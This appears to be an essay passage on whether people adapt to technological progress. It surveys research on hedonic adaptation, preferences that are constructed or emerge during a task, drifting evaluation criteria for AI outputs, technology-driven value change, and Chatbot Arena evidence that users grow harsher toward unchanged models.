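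Studies that follow the same people for years also count against complete adaptation. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, research in the 2000s on widowhood, divorce and unemployment overturned the belief that people can get used to any circumstances. In panels lasting up to several decades, most people's life satisfaction was stable, but about a fifth had large and lasting rises or falls. Life satisfaction also declines in the last years of life, which suggests that people don't fully adapt to failing health. The stability of the majority isn't strong evidence for the treadmill, since many of these people may have had no major change to adapt to.

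Income is the case closest to technological progress, because both give people more of what they want. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, who used their phones to record how they felt several times a day. Average happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, even well above $200,000. The exception was the least happy 15 to 20%, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and very little after that. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement or clinical depression.

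If people adapted completely to their incomes, those who had been rich for years should feel no better than those who had been poor for years. The data seem to contradict this, but they compare different people at one time instead of following the same people through pay rises. Happier people may earn more, and people on high incomes may have had more recent rises, which would lift their satisfaction until they adapted. The differences are also small, with median happiness only about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000 on a 100-point scale.

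Lottery prizes and high salaries also differ from most new technology because they go to some people and not to their neighbours. The relevant evidence for gains that everyone shares is the *Easterlin paradox*, named after economist Richard Easterlin. Richer people report being more satisfied than poorer people in the same country, but in many countries average life satisfaction has stayed flat through decades of economic growth. Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their lives by material standards that rise with everyone's income.

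Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, offer another explanation. Surveys usually ask people to place themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 may stand for the best possible life for them. As the world improves, the best possible life improves too, so the same 7 may stand for more satisfaction than it used to. Prati and Senik call this *rescaling*. In the formula's terms, a treadmill means that *r* has risen and *s* hasn't, whereas rescaling means that *s* has risen but people need more of it before they give themselves a 7.

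To correct for rescaling, Prati and Senik compare how people rated their lives at the time with how people later rate the same period. Suppose Americans rated their lives 7 on average in one decade and 7 again ten years later, but in the second survey rated their earlier lives 5. If their memories are accurate, they now give a 5 to a life they once gave a 7, so today's 7 describes a better life. After allowing for memory errors, this method turns the flat American trend from the 1950s to the early 2000s into a substantial rise, on a par with economic growth.

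A believer in the treadmill can reply that people misremember, and that they may judge their old flat and car by today's standard and wrongly conclude that they were unhappy with them. Prati and Senik accept that misremembering and rescaling predict the same survey answers, that no study has definitively separated them, and that both may be partly true. Their corrected series shows how Americans' satisfaction changed if rescaling is the right explanation. Findings of incomplete recovery are open to the same doubt because they also rely on people's ratings. Some studies have found that people who become disabled partly recover their old scores, but these people may be feeling better or may have lowered what they mean by a 7.

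### What is left when adaptation is partial

The formula needs only one more term to allow for partial adaptation. Let *p* be the share of a gain that the standard eventually absorbs. With quality and standard both starting at zero, the rule becomes

next period's *r* = *r* + *k*(*p* × *q* − *r*).

If *p* is 1, the result is the treadmill again. If *p* is 0.7 and *k* is still 0.2, the standard rises toward 7 instead of 10 after a single gain of 10. Satisfaction falls from 10 to 8.6, 7.5, 6.6 and 5.9, and eventually settles at 3. In general, the lasting gain is (1 − *p*) times the improvement.

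Frederick and Loewenstein instead allow for lasting gains by adding to the formula a constant for things that feel good whatever a person is used to. If 3 of the 10 points are of this kind and people adapt completely to the other 7, satisfaction follows exactly the same path. The needs that Epicurus thought had a limit would be natural candidates for this constant.

If people adapt only partially and quality keeps rising, their satisfaction depends on the level of quality as well as how fast it rises. If quality rises by 1 in every period, satisfaction approaches (1 − *p*) × *q* + *p*/*k*. With *p* at 0.7, that is about 33 when quality reaches 100 and about 63 when it reaches 200, whereas someone who adapts completely stays at 5. Even a small departure from complete adaptation matters if progress goes far enough. If *p* is 0.95 and progress stops for good at a quality of 100, satisfaction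 settles at 5, a level that someone who adapts completely can maintain only while quality keeps rising.

People would end up dissatisfied with a technology that never gets worse only if *p* were greater than 1. If it were 1.1, a gain of 10 would please someone for eleven periods, and from the twelfth on, what she had would always be slightly below her standard. Her own experience of the technology couldn't raise her standard above what she had, because an average of past experiences can't be higher than the best of them. Other people's better equipment could, but only until everyone had the best available. After that, her standard could stay above what she had only if she could imagine something better.

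## The view that people find out what they want by using a thing

People often can't imagine something better until they see it. Many psychologists who study decisions think people often work out how they rank their options only when they have to choose, and that the form of the question affects the ranking. A system can't learn such a preference in advance, because the person doesn't have it yet. The views covered so far assume instead that a person already ranks the options before she meets them, even if the standard she judges them by keeps changing.

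### Rankings that depend on the question

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on gambling, which Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews. He and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets looked like this:

| | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) | gain of 9 chips |
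| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) | gain of 9 chips |

Players chose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked for more money to sell the long shot.

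No single ranking of the two bets can produce both answers. Slovic argues that people choosing between the bets look mainly at the chance of winning, while people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough. As evidence, he reports that such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, which don't suggest a price so directly.

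Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had three times chosen a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. He valued the bet he had chosen at 400 points each time, but the bet he had rejected at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said yes.

People who answer like this can lose money in the same way as the stamp collector. Suppose a woman values the long shot at ten chips and the safe bet at seven. An experimenter sells her the long shot for ten, swaps it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for seven. She has lost three chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that they could keep taking money from some people this way.

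Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, including that players might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted under their controls. Later researchers eliminated them in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

In an experiment on road safety, 67% of people who chose between two programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in so that the two were equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a choice of the programme that saved more lives. Believers in fixed preferences could say that the casino players were nearly indifferent between two bets of equal average value, and that the pricing question distorted their answers,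 but near-indifference is a less convincing explanation for the road safety results. Perhaps either choosing or filling in the number brings out what people really want, but someone would have to say which, and Slovic warns against assuming that choices are true preferences and prices are errors.

His claim is about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. A tea drinker may already know that she prefers tea. Kanwal and Tran describe a similar limit in research on choices that change preferences. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, but mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So people seem to construct preferences mainly where they have no firm ones.

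This also changes the job of anyone who asks people what they want. Slovic quotes an article he co-wrote on surveys that put a money value on wetlands or clean air. It recommends that survey designers work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects."

### Standards and problems that move during the search

Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited knowledge, had already described how a person's standard can change while she looks for a solution. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he considers a person who takes the first option that meets her standard, which he calls an *aspiration level*. The standard rises when she finds good enough options easily and falls when she doesn't. One of his examples is a person selling a house, who sets a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. If she asks for 400,000 dollars and no offer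 in a month exceeds 350,000, she will probably lower her price.

In the adaptation formula, a person's standard depends on what she has had. Simon's model bases it on what she learns she could get, so seeing a neighbour's offers could raise it before she has sold anything. But if nothing meets her standard, it drops until something does, which is a problem for the pessimist. Simon thinks people may adjust more readily in one direction than in the other, and that persistent people look for more options before they settle for less. A very persistent person could therefore stay dissatisfied for a long time.

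He mentions, but does not build into his model, that experience may also change how much a person values the outcomes. An organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese." This could mean that eating cheese creates the liking or uncovers it, as with the woman and the celeriac.

Simon's house seller at least knows that she wants a good price for her house. In 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that planners often don't know even that much. They called such problems *wicked*, because attempts to solve them change people's understanding of what the problem is. Suppose a town council wants less traffic on the main street and publishes a plan for a bypass. Shopkeepers then realise that they would lose customers, and residents realise that they would like to walk down the middle of the street. The council started with a traffic problem and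 now has to decide what the town centre is for. Rittel and Webber thought that nobody can tell when such a problem is solved, and that planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience.

### Targets that take shape during the work

Fourati and colleagues build on these ideas to explain why people may stay involved in work that AI systems can do well. They accept two familiar reasons, that AI systems still make mistakes and that people may want to take part or may have to answer for the result. But their main reason is *target emergence*. They use *target* to mean whatever determines what counts as success at a given moment, including preferences and standards. They argue that in some tasks the target takes shape only as the person reacts to drafts.

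They write this as

*G*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*H*ₜ).

Here *G*ₜ₊₁ is the target at the next round and *H*ₜ is the whole history of the interaction, including the earlier drafts, what the person and the system did, and how the person judged the results. Φ is whatever process turns that history into a new target. In the usual approach, the drafts improve while the target stays at its starting point, *G*₀. On Fourati and colleagues' account, two people could make the same request and end up with different targets because they saw different drafts.

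The formula also fits a target that never moves, since Φ could return *G*₀ every time. It states their claim precisely but gives no reason to believe it.

The main example is a woman who asks an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop. If she asks for a brighter picture, she changes only the picture. If she asks to see several camera angles before the system refines one, she changes the method. But after seeing a few pictures, she may say that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café instead. This changes the target, so making the modern coffee shop more beautiful won't help.

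Fourati and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a target can emerge, and her remark fits all of them:

- A *revealed* target existed before, but the person couldn't express it. She may always have had a cosy place in mind and only lacked the words for it.
- A *refined* target was vague and becomes specific. She may have wanted somewhere inviting, and learned from the pictures that to her this means soft light and armchairs.
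- A *constituted* target is new. She may really have wanted steel and glass, and the pictures led her to judge coffee shops by how restful they look.

Fourati and colleagues say that an interaction has *converged* when the person's target has barely moved for a while and she approves of the target, the method and the result. But the target can stop moving while she is still dissatisfied, perhaps because the system can't draw the café she now has in mind. She may even reject a picture that she thinks is an excellent modern coffee shop, because she no longer wants one.

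### How people's rules changed as they graded

The best-known evidence that people find out what they want by using an AI system comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). Nine people with experience building products on language models spent up to 40 minutes using a tool for writing automatic checks on a model's answers. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. The participants decided what made an answer good, marked answers as good or bad, and thought aloud as they worked.

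Five of the nine participants changed their rules during the task. They added rules when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted rules they already had. Two of them required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. At first they failed any answer with a single exception, but after seeing more answers they decided it was enough if most of the entities were proper nouns. A sixth participant noticed that the model sometimes kept a hashtag such as #Nike and sometimes wrote only "Nike", and began to wonder what the rule against hashtags was supposed to rule out. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

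Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need rules to grade answers, but they have to grade answers to find out what their rules are. The change in the proper-noun rule resembles Simon's falling aspiration level, so criteria drift can make people easier to please as well as harder. Criteria drift also makes recorded judgments less reliable. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. A reward model trained on those marks would learn a rule that the participant had already begun to doubt.

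Shankar and colleagues think the participants' rules would not have settled even with more time, because people adapt their rules to the answers they see, and new answers keep coming. They compare this to courts, which go on interpreting the law as new cases arrive. The comparison is reasonable, but a 40-minute session can't show whether it holds. No one in the study spent the same time thinking about the rules without seeing answers, so some of the changes may have come from thinking longer.

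Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recorded what people wanted from chatbot answers before and after seeing some. They worked with five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Each participant read a request to a chatbot, such as one for weight-loss advice, and listed what a good answer should contain. The participant then read answers from three models and revised the list. Participants did this for three requests, spending about 10 minutes on each list and about 15 on each revision.

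Before they saw any answers, the experts wrote down many of their professional standards, such as limits on added sugar in breakfast cereals and acceptable calorie deficits for people trying to lose weight. After reading the answers, they paid more attention to presentation. The dietitians at first wrote no rules about whether an answer was easy to understand, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling because an answer had recommended them. She presumably disapproved of these diets already, so the rule looks more like a preference she hadn't yet stated than a new one.

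Participants also began to write rules about whatever the answers happened to contain, such as bulleted lists or an encouraging tone. Experts and lay users became more alike in this respect, and so did five language models given the same exercise. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or *overfitting*, tailoring a rule too closely to a few examples. Someone who reads three answers with bullet points may conclude that bullet points matter, but might have concluded something else from three other answers. The new rule would then be a constituted target, but not necessarily a better one.

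*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) applies similar reasoning to research ideas generated by AI. People rated them in two waves, and the researchers used the change in a control idea's rating to measure how far the raters' standards had moved. For example, if ratings of the system's ideas rose by 0.8 points between the waves and the control idea's rating rose by 0.6, only 0.2 points would be a real improvement. The researchers had tuned the system to the first wave's ratings, and without this correction they could have mistaken more generous ratings for better ideas.

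### Whether the target was there all along

Someone who believes preferences are fixed can accept all these findings. The music lover may have had the same taste all her life, and the woman who asked for a modern coffee shop may have wanted the café from the start without knowing it. Fourati and colleagues agree that this explains some cases of revealed targets. They think it works less well for refined targets, which begin only as a rough direction, and for constituted targets, where people come to judge by different considerations. Their example is a designer who begins by wanting visual elegance and ends up caring more about accessibility.

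This reply assumes that we can tell discovering a want from forming a new one. The designer may always have cared about accessibility and noticed it only when an elegant draft turned out to be hard to read. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that a defender can always find some fixed want that fits the behaviour. But a hidden target would be of little use to the developers of an AI system. If the woman can discover her target only by looking at pictures, the system has to show her pictures, whether she had the target all along or formed it while looking.

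Researchers could still test for a difference. Fourati and colleagues suggest looking for *path dependence*, in which people who begin with similar targets end up with different ones after seeing different proposals. They concede that ordinary changes of mind could look the same. The test would be stronger if researchers showed two randomly chosen groups different sequences of pictures and then showed both groups all the pictures. The groups' final choices should become similar if the targets were there all along, but some of the difference should last if the sequences helped to form the targets.

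The casino reversals could be tested in a similar way. The markets that eliminated reversals penalized inconsistency harshly, which gave people a reason to adopt any consistent ranking of the bets, whether or not it was their true one. The result would support the idea of hidden preferences only if people who began by choosing and people who began by naming prices settled on the same ranking.

### Whether a good predictor could skip the process

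Even if people form their preferences as they go, a capable enough system might predict where they will end up. Kanwal and Tran propose modelling preferences as changing through interaction with the system. With a very good model of this kind, a system could predict that the woman will come to want the café, and could draw it straight away.

Fourati and colleagues base part of their answer on a calculation. Suppose a person has only two possible targets and, in each round, a 5% chance of switching unpredictably from one to the other. Even a system that knows this rule exactly has at most a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance, about 0.6%, of predicting all of the next 100 rounds correctly.

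But to draw the right picture, the system needs to know only which one she ends up wanting. In this example it can't know that either, because after 100 rounds she is about equally likely to want either picture. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance in each round that she switches from the modern coffee shop to the café, and that she never switches back. The chance that she still wants the modern coffee shop after 100 rounds is again 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so a system that predicts the café will be right 99.4% of the time, though it can't tell when she will switch. Prediction may therefore work well if people's targets tend to change in one direction and badly if they switch back and forth, and we can't learn from arithmetic which they do. Fourati and colleagues claim only that some targets could be unpredictable in this way.

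Fourati and colleagues' other reply is better. Suppose the system predicts correctly and shows her the café at once. She may turn it down because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have led her to want it. The system could add an explanation that wins her over, but that explanation would take the place of the longer exploration. They conclude that the system has compressed her part in forming the target but not removed it.

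This is plausible for someone who asked for steel and got armchairs, but they offer no experiment to show how often it happens, and people do sometimes love a thing at first sight. They also concede a lot in this reply, because if one picture and two sentences can replace an afternoon of looking, she only has to give a moment's agreement, and most of the work can be automated after all.

A harder problem for prediction is that what she comes to want depends on what the system does. A different picture with a different explanation might have led her to want a bookshop. If so, she has no single future preference to predict, and the system can only predict what she would come to want after each thing it might show her. Better predictions would give it more information about these outcomes, but wouldn't settle which one it should bring about.

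### Tasks that can be finished

Fourati and colleagues accept that none of this applies to tasks with a settled target, such as converting units. They add that a larger task may have a settled part. Once the woman has decided on the café, the system can produce the picture in six sizes for the menu, the window and the website without her looking at anything more. A designer can work out the aims of a project with the system and then hand over the routine work.

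People who discover what they want during a task can still get it by the end. The woman may leave with exactly the café she wants, although nobody could have drawn it for her that morning. To support the pessimist's conclusion, we would need evidence that what people want usually keeps changing as they work, or that each finished task leaves them wanting something new. Fourati and colleagues don't estimate how often either happens, and Shankar and colleagues and Szymanski and colleagues ran sessions of at most an hour and a half, which is too short to find out.

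## The view that technologies change what people value

The woman choosing a picture of a café changed what she wanted in an afternoon. Values usually change more slowly, but a change in them matters more because one value guides many preferences. If years of using chatbots led the schoolteacher to think that she should write to parents in her own words, the technology would have created a want that even a better chatbot could not satisfy.

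Some philosophers think that new technologies often change people's views of what matters and what is right. This claim is compatible with the belief that moral truth never changes.

### How a device can change what seems to matter

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that tools *mediate* between people and the world, shaping what people notice and what they can do about it. An ultrasound scan, one of his examples, shows a fetus as a separate body and lets doctors measure features that indicate its health, such as the fold at the back of the neck. The parents now see the fetus as a possible patient. Where abortion is available, they may also have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, which they would not have thought of as a decision before.

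Verbeek thinks the scan can change parents' views in different directions. Parents who already regard a fetus as a child may feel this more strongly when they see it, while others may come to think of a congenital disease as suffering they should prevent. This account of how scans affect people's thinking is plausible, but it doesn't show how many parents changed their minds. Kanwal and Tran similarly describe tools in general as directing attention to some features of a situation and away from others.

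Other philosophers have looked for mechanisms besides perception. Danaher and Sætra proposed six in 2023, and these examples are mostly theirs:

| What the technology changes | Example | What people may come to think |
|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators keep a body going after the brain has stopped working | Doctors may maintain the body so that they can transplant its organs |
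| The cost of an option | Reliable contraception makes pregnancy unlikely | Sex outside marriage is acceptable |
| Whom people can have relationships with | The internet connects people who live far apart | We have duties to distant strangers |
| What people expect of each other | Mobile phones make people reachable everywhere | Someone who doesn't answer owes an explanation |
| Who has power | Citizens can film the police | Officials should be open about what they do |
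| How people see a situation | Ultrasound shows the fetus | The fetus is a patient |

One change in values can lead to another. Once sex outside marriage was acceptable, some unmarried couples had children because they used no contraception or it failed. As these births became more familiar, they also lost much of their stigma, even though contraception had made each couple less likely to have an unplanned child.

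*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that moral concepts help determine a technology's effects. Ventilators raised the question of whether a patient with a beating heart and no brain function was alive, and the concept of brain death gave doctors a way to answer it. A society with the same machines but different concepts might have reached a different moral conclusion.

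Some apparent changes in values are only rises in standards. Some researchers argue that washing machines didn't save women much work, because families began to expect cleaner clothes and so women did more washing. Those families may have valued cleanliness as much as before. But if the machine also led people to think that a wife should have a career outside the home, it changed their view of how people ought to live.

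### Google Glass and the meaning of privacy

In 2013 Google introduced Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera and an internet connection. The company promised wearers control over their technology, including their data. This promise reflects a common understanding of privacy as control over information about oneself. But people near a wearer had no such control. They couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming them, which made them suspicious on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms.

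In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions about Google Glass and saw people working out new meanings of privacy. For some, it now included what sociologists call civil inattention, the courtesy of noticing strangers in public and then looking away. Others were concerned with how they present themselves to different people, or with whether a passing moment should become a permanent record.

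Someone who believes that values are stable can object that these people disliked Glass because it threatened the privacy they already valued, and that the device only made them apply that value to a new situation. Similarly, a person who thinks stealing is wrong doesn't acquire a new value the first time she hears about credit card fraud. This is a good objection, and an existing concern for privacy probably explains much of the reaction.

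But like the theory of stable tastes, this objection can explain any change if we describe the value broadly enough. "I should control my data" and "strangers should not observe me" are both about privacy, but a company could meet one demand without meeting the other. If we describe the value even more broadly, as wanting respect from others, it is hard to imagine any finding that would count as a change of values.

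It is more useful to ask whether the new understanding carries over to other things. Suppose a man who never minded doorbell cameras meets a Glass wearer, and afterwards objects to doorbell cameras, dashboard cameras and friends who film at parties. Something that guides many of his preferences has changed, whatever we call it. If he objects only to Glass, he has probably just applied a value he already held. Online discussions can't settle this because they don't record what the same people thought about other cameras before and after Glass.

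Values that look new can also turn out to be old. The early internet encouraged people to keep everything, until people began losing jobs over old photographs and long-past convictions. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a "right to be forgotten" in a case against Google. But Britain had allowed people to leave some old convictions behind since 1974. People may always have thought that a person's past should fade, but seldom needed to say so while it faded by itself. Similarly, TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* describes truth and harm prevention as new values that emerged on online platforms as fake news and polarisation spread. Neither value is new, though it may be new for people to expect platforms to uphold them.

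### Private values and shared ones

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "value". Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, explains that many psychologists treat values as part of an individual's personality. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, all people share ten basic values, so a technology can make one of them more important relative to the others but can't create a new one. For many sociologists, values are shared ideas of the good that people expect each other to respect. New values of this kind can appear, and people have to reckon with them whether or not they agree.

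Private and shared values can differ because people don't always know what others think. Everyone in a village may dislike a custom and still follow it because each person believes the rest approve. In surveys from Sudan, Djibouti and Burkina Faso, personal support for female genital cutting was low although the practice was widespread. In such a place, a technology that let people find out what their neighbours thought could end a custom quickly without changing anyone's private values.

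The contraceptive pill shows how hard it is to tell whether a technology changes people's values or helps them act on values they already hold. When the pill reached the Netherlands around 1963, the dominant sexual morality was still conservative. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it, and attitudes to sex became much more liberal during the 1960s and 1970s. But van de Poel cites evidence that people's private values had begun to shift before the pill arrived. On this account, the pill made it easier for people to act on views some already held, and the shared morality changed as more of them did so.

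This can't be the whole explanation, since condoms had existed for centuries. Van de Poel points to two other features of the pill. Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe unreliable contraceptives because they feared they would lead to more abortions, and the pill was reliable enough to remove that worry. A woman could also take it without implying anything about whether she planned to have sex, which made it less taboo.

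The pill may also have led people to see pregnancy as something to plan, which made them less willing to accept an accidental one. Van de Poel reports this as a possible reason why the Dutch abortion rate hardly changed. There may have been fewer accidental pregnancies, with a larger share of them ending in abortion. If so, the pill satisfied people so well that they became harder to satisfy in one respect. This account is difficult to test, because the Netherlands was becoming richer at the same time and we can't observe the same country without the pill.

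Van de Poel doubts that any general law governs how technologies change what people value. In *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, Hopster and colleagues (2022) also find several different mechanisms, along with some general patterns, in four historical cases of radical moral change.

### Value change as a problem for designers

Some engineers try to build values such as privacy or safety into a device from the start. If the device changes people's values, or their understanding of them, they may judge it by considerations its designers never had in mind. In *Design for value change*, van de Poel (2018) notes that the literature on value-sensitive design had paid little attention to this, and proposes adaptability, flexibility and robustness as technical features for dealing with it.

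Some invented examples based on Glass can illustrate these ideas. A camera that owners could remove would make the device adaptable. Software that let Google add a recording signal later would make it flexible. Spectacles that only displayed information would be robust, because people would probably accept them under most understandings of privacy, but they would also do less.

In the 2022 article, van de Poel suggests treating value change as a change in people's justified beliefs about what is valuable. People often learn how a technology affects their lives only by living with it, so they may have better reasons for their later judgment than for their first. A company could therefore design a product for everything people had reason to care about at the time and still find that it had become unacceptable. Van de Poel recommends introducing technologies more experimentally, so that people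 learn about their effects sooner, and designing them to be easy to change afterwards. Values may still never settle, but with these measures a change in values need not make a technology useless.

### Television in India and Brazil

Television provides better evidence of cause and effect than Glass or the pill because it reached different places at different times. Researchers can compare people who had just received it with similar people who hadn't.

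Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, followed the same people in rural India for three years as cable television spread. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say it is acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters, and they reported more autonomy. More girls went to school, and women had fewer children, mainly because they waited longer between births. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of schooling among the women.

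To illustrate such a comparison with invented numbers, suppose the share of women who accept wife-beating falls from 60% to 45% in a village that gets cable, and from 60% to 55% in one that doesn't. Researchers would assume that the first village would have seen a five-point fall anyway, and attribute the other ten points to cable. This would be a mistake if attitudes there had already been changing faster before cable came, perhaps because a road or a school had opened. Jensen and Oster argue that earlier differences in trends don't explain their results.

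The mechanism is less clear. *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, a reanalysis of the data by Iversen and Palmer-Jones, found that the effects varied with education and viewing habits, and that cable increased women's autonomy specifically in households that did not own a television. If programmes changed women's values directly, we would expect the largest effect on those who could watch at home. Perhaps women without a set watched at a neighbour's house, and going out more made them more independent, whatever they watched.

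The answers about violence are also self-reported, and a woman who learned from television that city people disapprove of wife-beating might have given the answer she thought was respectable. Such misreporting is less likely to explain the fall in births. But she might also have always hated being beaten, and learned from cable only that other women didn't put up with it. Jensen and Oster describe cable as a source of information about other ways of life, which fits the view that knowledge changes while basic preferences stay the same.

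One network, Globo, made nearly all of Brazil's soap operas, or *novelas*, and the families in them were much smaller than real Brazilian families. Globo's signal reached some areas years before others. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used this difference in timing and census data from 1970 to 1991 in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, and found that women in areas with the signal had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner instead of starting later.

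The names parents chose for their children and the content of the novelas suggest that the programmes themselves contributed to the decline in family size. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the result arose because Globo expanded first into places where families were already shrinking. The decline also doesn't seem to have happened simply because television gave couples something else to do in the evening.

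The Brazilian study is good evidence that television influenced what people chose, but much weaker evidence that it changed their values, because census data show how many children people had and not why. Some viewers may have come to value a small family. Others may have wanted to stop at three children all along, and only now believed that their neighbours would accept it.

New media do not necessarily have effects on this scale. In the American panels described earlier, few adults permanently changed their answers, although smartphones and social media were spreading at the time. Cable may have had a larger effect in Indian villages because it showed people a way of life much further from their own.

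### Whether wants that production creates are worth satisfying

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), Galbraith attacked the case for economic growth by arguing that technology and business create wants. Economists justified producing more goods by pointing to the wants those goods satisfied. Galbraith replied that in rich countries production creates many of these wants, both through advertising and because people want what their neighbours have. He called this the *dependence effect*. He didn't apply it to basic needs, since hungry people want food without being persuaded.

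Suppose a family wants ten things and owns eight. Manufacturers then enable it to own twelve, but their advertising makes it want fourteen, so it still lacks two. Galbraith compared such a society to a squirrel trying to keep up with the wheel it is turning. He thought we can't show that the extra goods are valuable merely by pointing out that people want them, though he didn't conclude that they are worthless.

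The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that Galbraith's conclusion doesn't follow. Hayek thought that people are born with very few wants beyond food, shelter and sex, and learn the rest from others. Nobody would feel a need for novels if nobody had written any, but this doesn't make literature unimportant. He also argued that a producer can influence what people want but can't determine it, because it competes with many other producers and with everything else that shapes people's tastes.

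Hayek is right that learning a want from someone else doesn't make it less valuable, but Galbraith's argument still holds in a narrower form. A smoker who lights a cigarette mostly relieves a craving that earlier cigarettes caused, and might have been just as well off if he had never started. But a reader who finishes a novel has usually gained something besides relief from wanting to read it. Both learned their wants from what producers offered, so we have to look at what people gain from satisfying a want, which we can't tell from its origin.

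Television's effect on families doesn't fit Galbraith's circle very well, because neither the cable operators nor Globo sold small families. If an Indian woman learned from a serial that wives need not accept beatings, her wish to be safe seems no less her own. But cable can't keep her safe, so the technology strengthened a want that it couldn't satisfy. Hayek's point about competition is less reassuring in Brazil, where one company produced almost all the novelas, and would be even less so if most people came to rely on a few AI systems for advice.

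## Evidence that people judge the same AI more harshly over time

If AI users resemble Galbraith's family, whose wants grow with what it owns, they should become less satisfied with a chatbot that stays the same while better ones appear. Users' frequent complaints that a chatbot has got worse are weak evidence of rising standards, because companies sometimes change the model behind a product name. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six measures in OpenAI's own tests, so complaints that ChatGPT had become less reliable would have been accurate.

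### Blind votes on models that never changed

A better test needs a product that stays the same and judges who don't know which product they are judging. Chen and colleagues found both on Chatbot Arena, a public website. A visitor writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and can vote for either answer, call it a tie, or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

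Chen and colleagues analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes in which both models were fixed versions, either dated versions that a company publishes as unchanging or models that anyone can download in a single finished form. They left out 23 model names that could refer to different versions at different times.

In their account of a vote, a visitor sees quality *q*A in one answer and *q*B in the other, and has a standard *r*. She votes "both are bad" when

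max(*q*A, *q*B) < *r*,

which means that even the better answer falls short of her standard. Otherwise she picks the better one. The invented numbers below show several ways in which her vote on the same two models could change.

| | Quality she sees in A | Quality she sees in B | Her standard | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 6 | 4 | 5 | A is better |
| Later, with a higher standard | 6 | 4 | 7 | Both are bad |
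| Later, noticing more faults | 4 | 2 | 5 | Both are bad |
| Later, with a harder request | 4 | 2 | 5 | Both are bad |

A person who always prefers A to B may still judge the same AI more harshly over time. This reflects a change in her only if her standards have risen or she has become better at noticing flaws, so Chen and colleagues had to check whether something else had changed.

Chen and colleagues also had to account for changes in which models the site showed, so they compared each pair of models only with itself at different times. Suppose visitors reject both answers from a weak pair 30% of the time in 2023 and 35% in 2024, and from a strong pair 10% and then 15% of the time. If the site shows mostly the weak pair in 2023 and mostly the strong pair in 2024, the overall rejection rate falls by about half even though visitors have become harsher on both pairs.

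The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, give or take about 0.35, and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, but fourteen had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of these votes rose for all fourteen pairs, and their combined share went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

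The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. When visitors picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. That share showed no trend from January to August 2024, while rejections rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first few months, but 92% of the votes come from 2024. So visitors kept ranking the models in much the same way while accepting fewer of their answers, a change that a reward model fitted only to their picks would not have captured.

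### Harder requests, different settings and a new page

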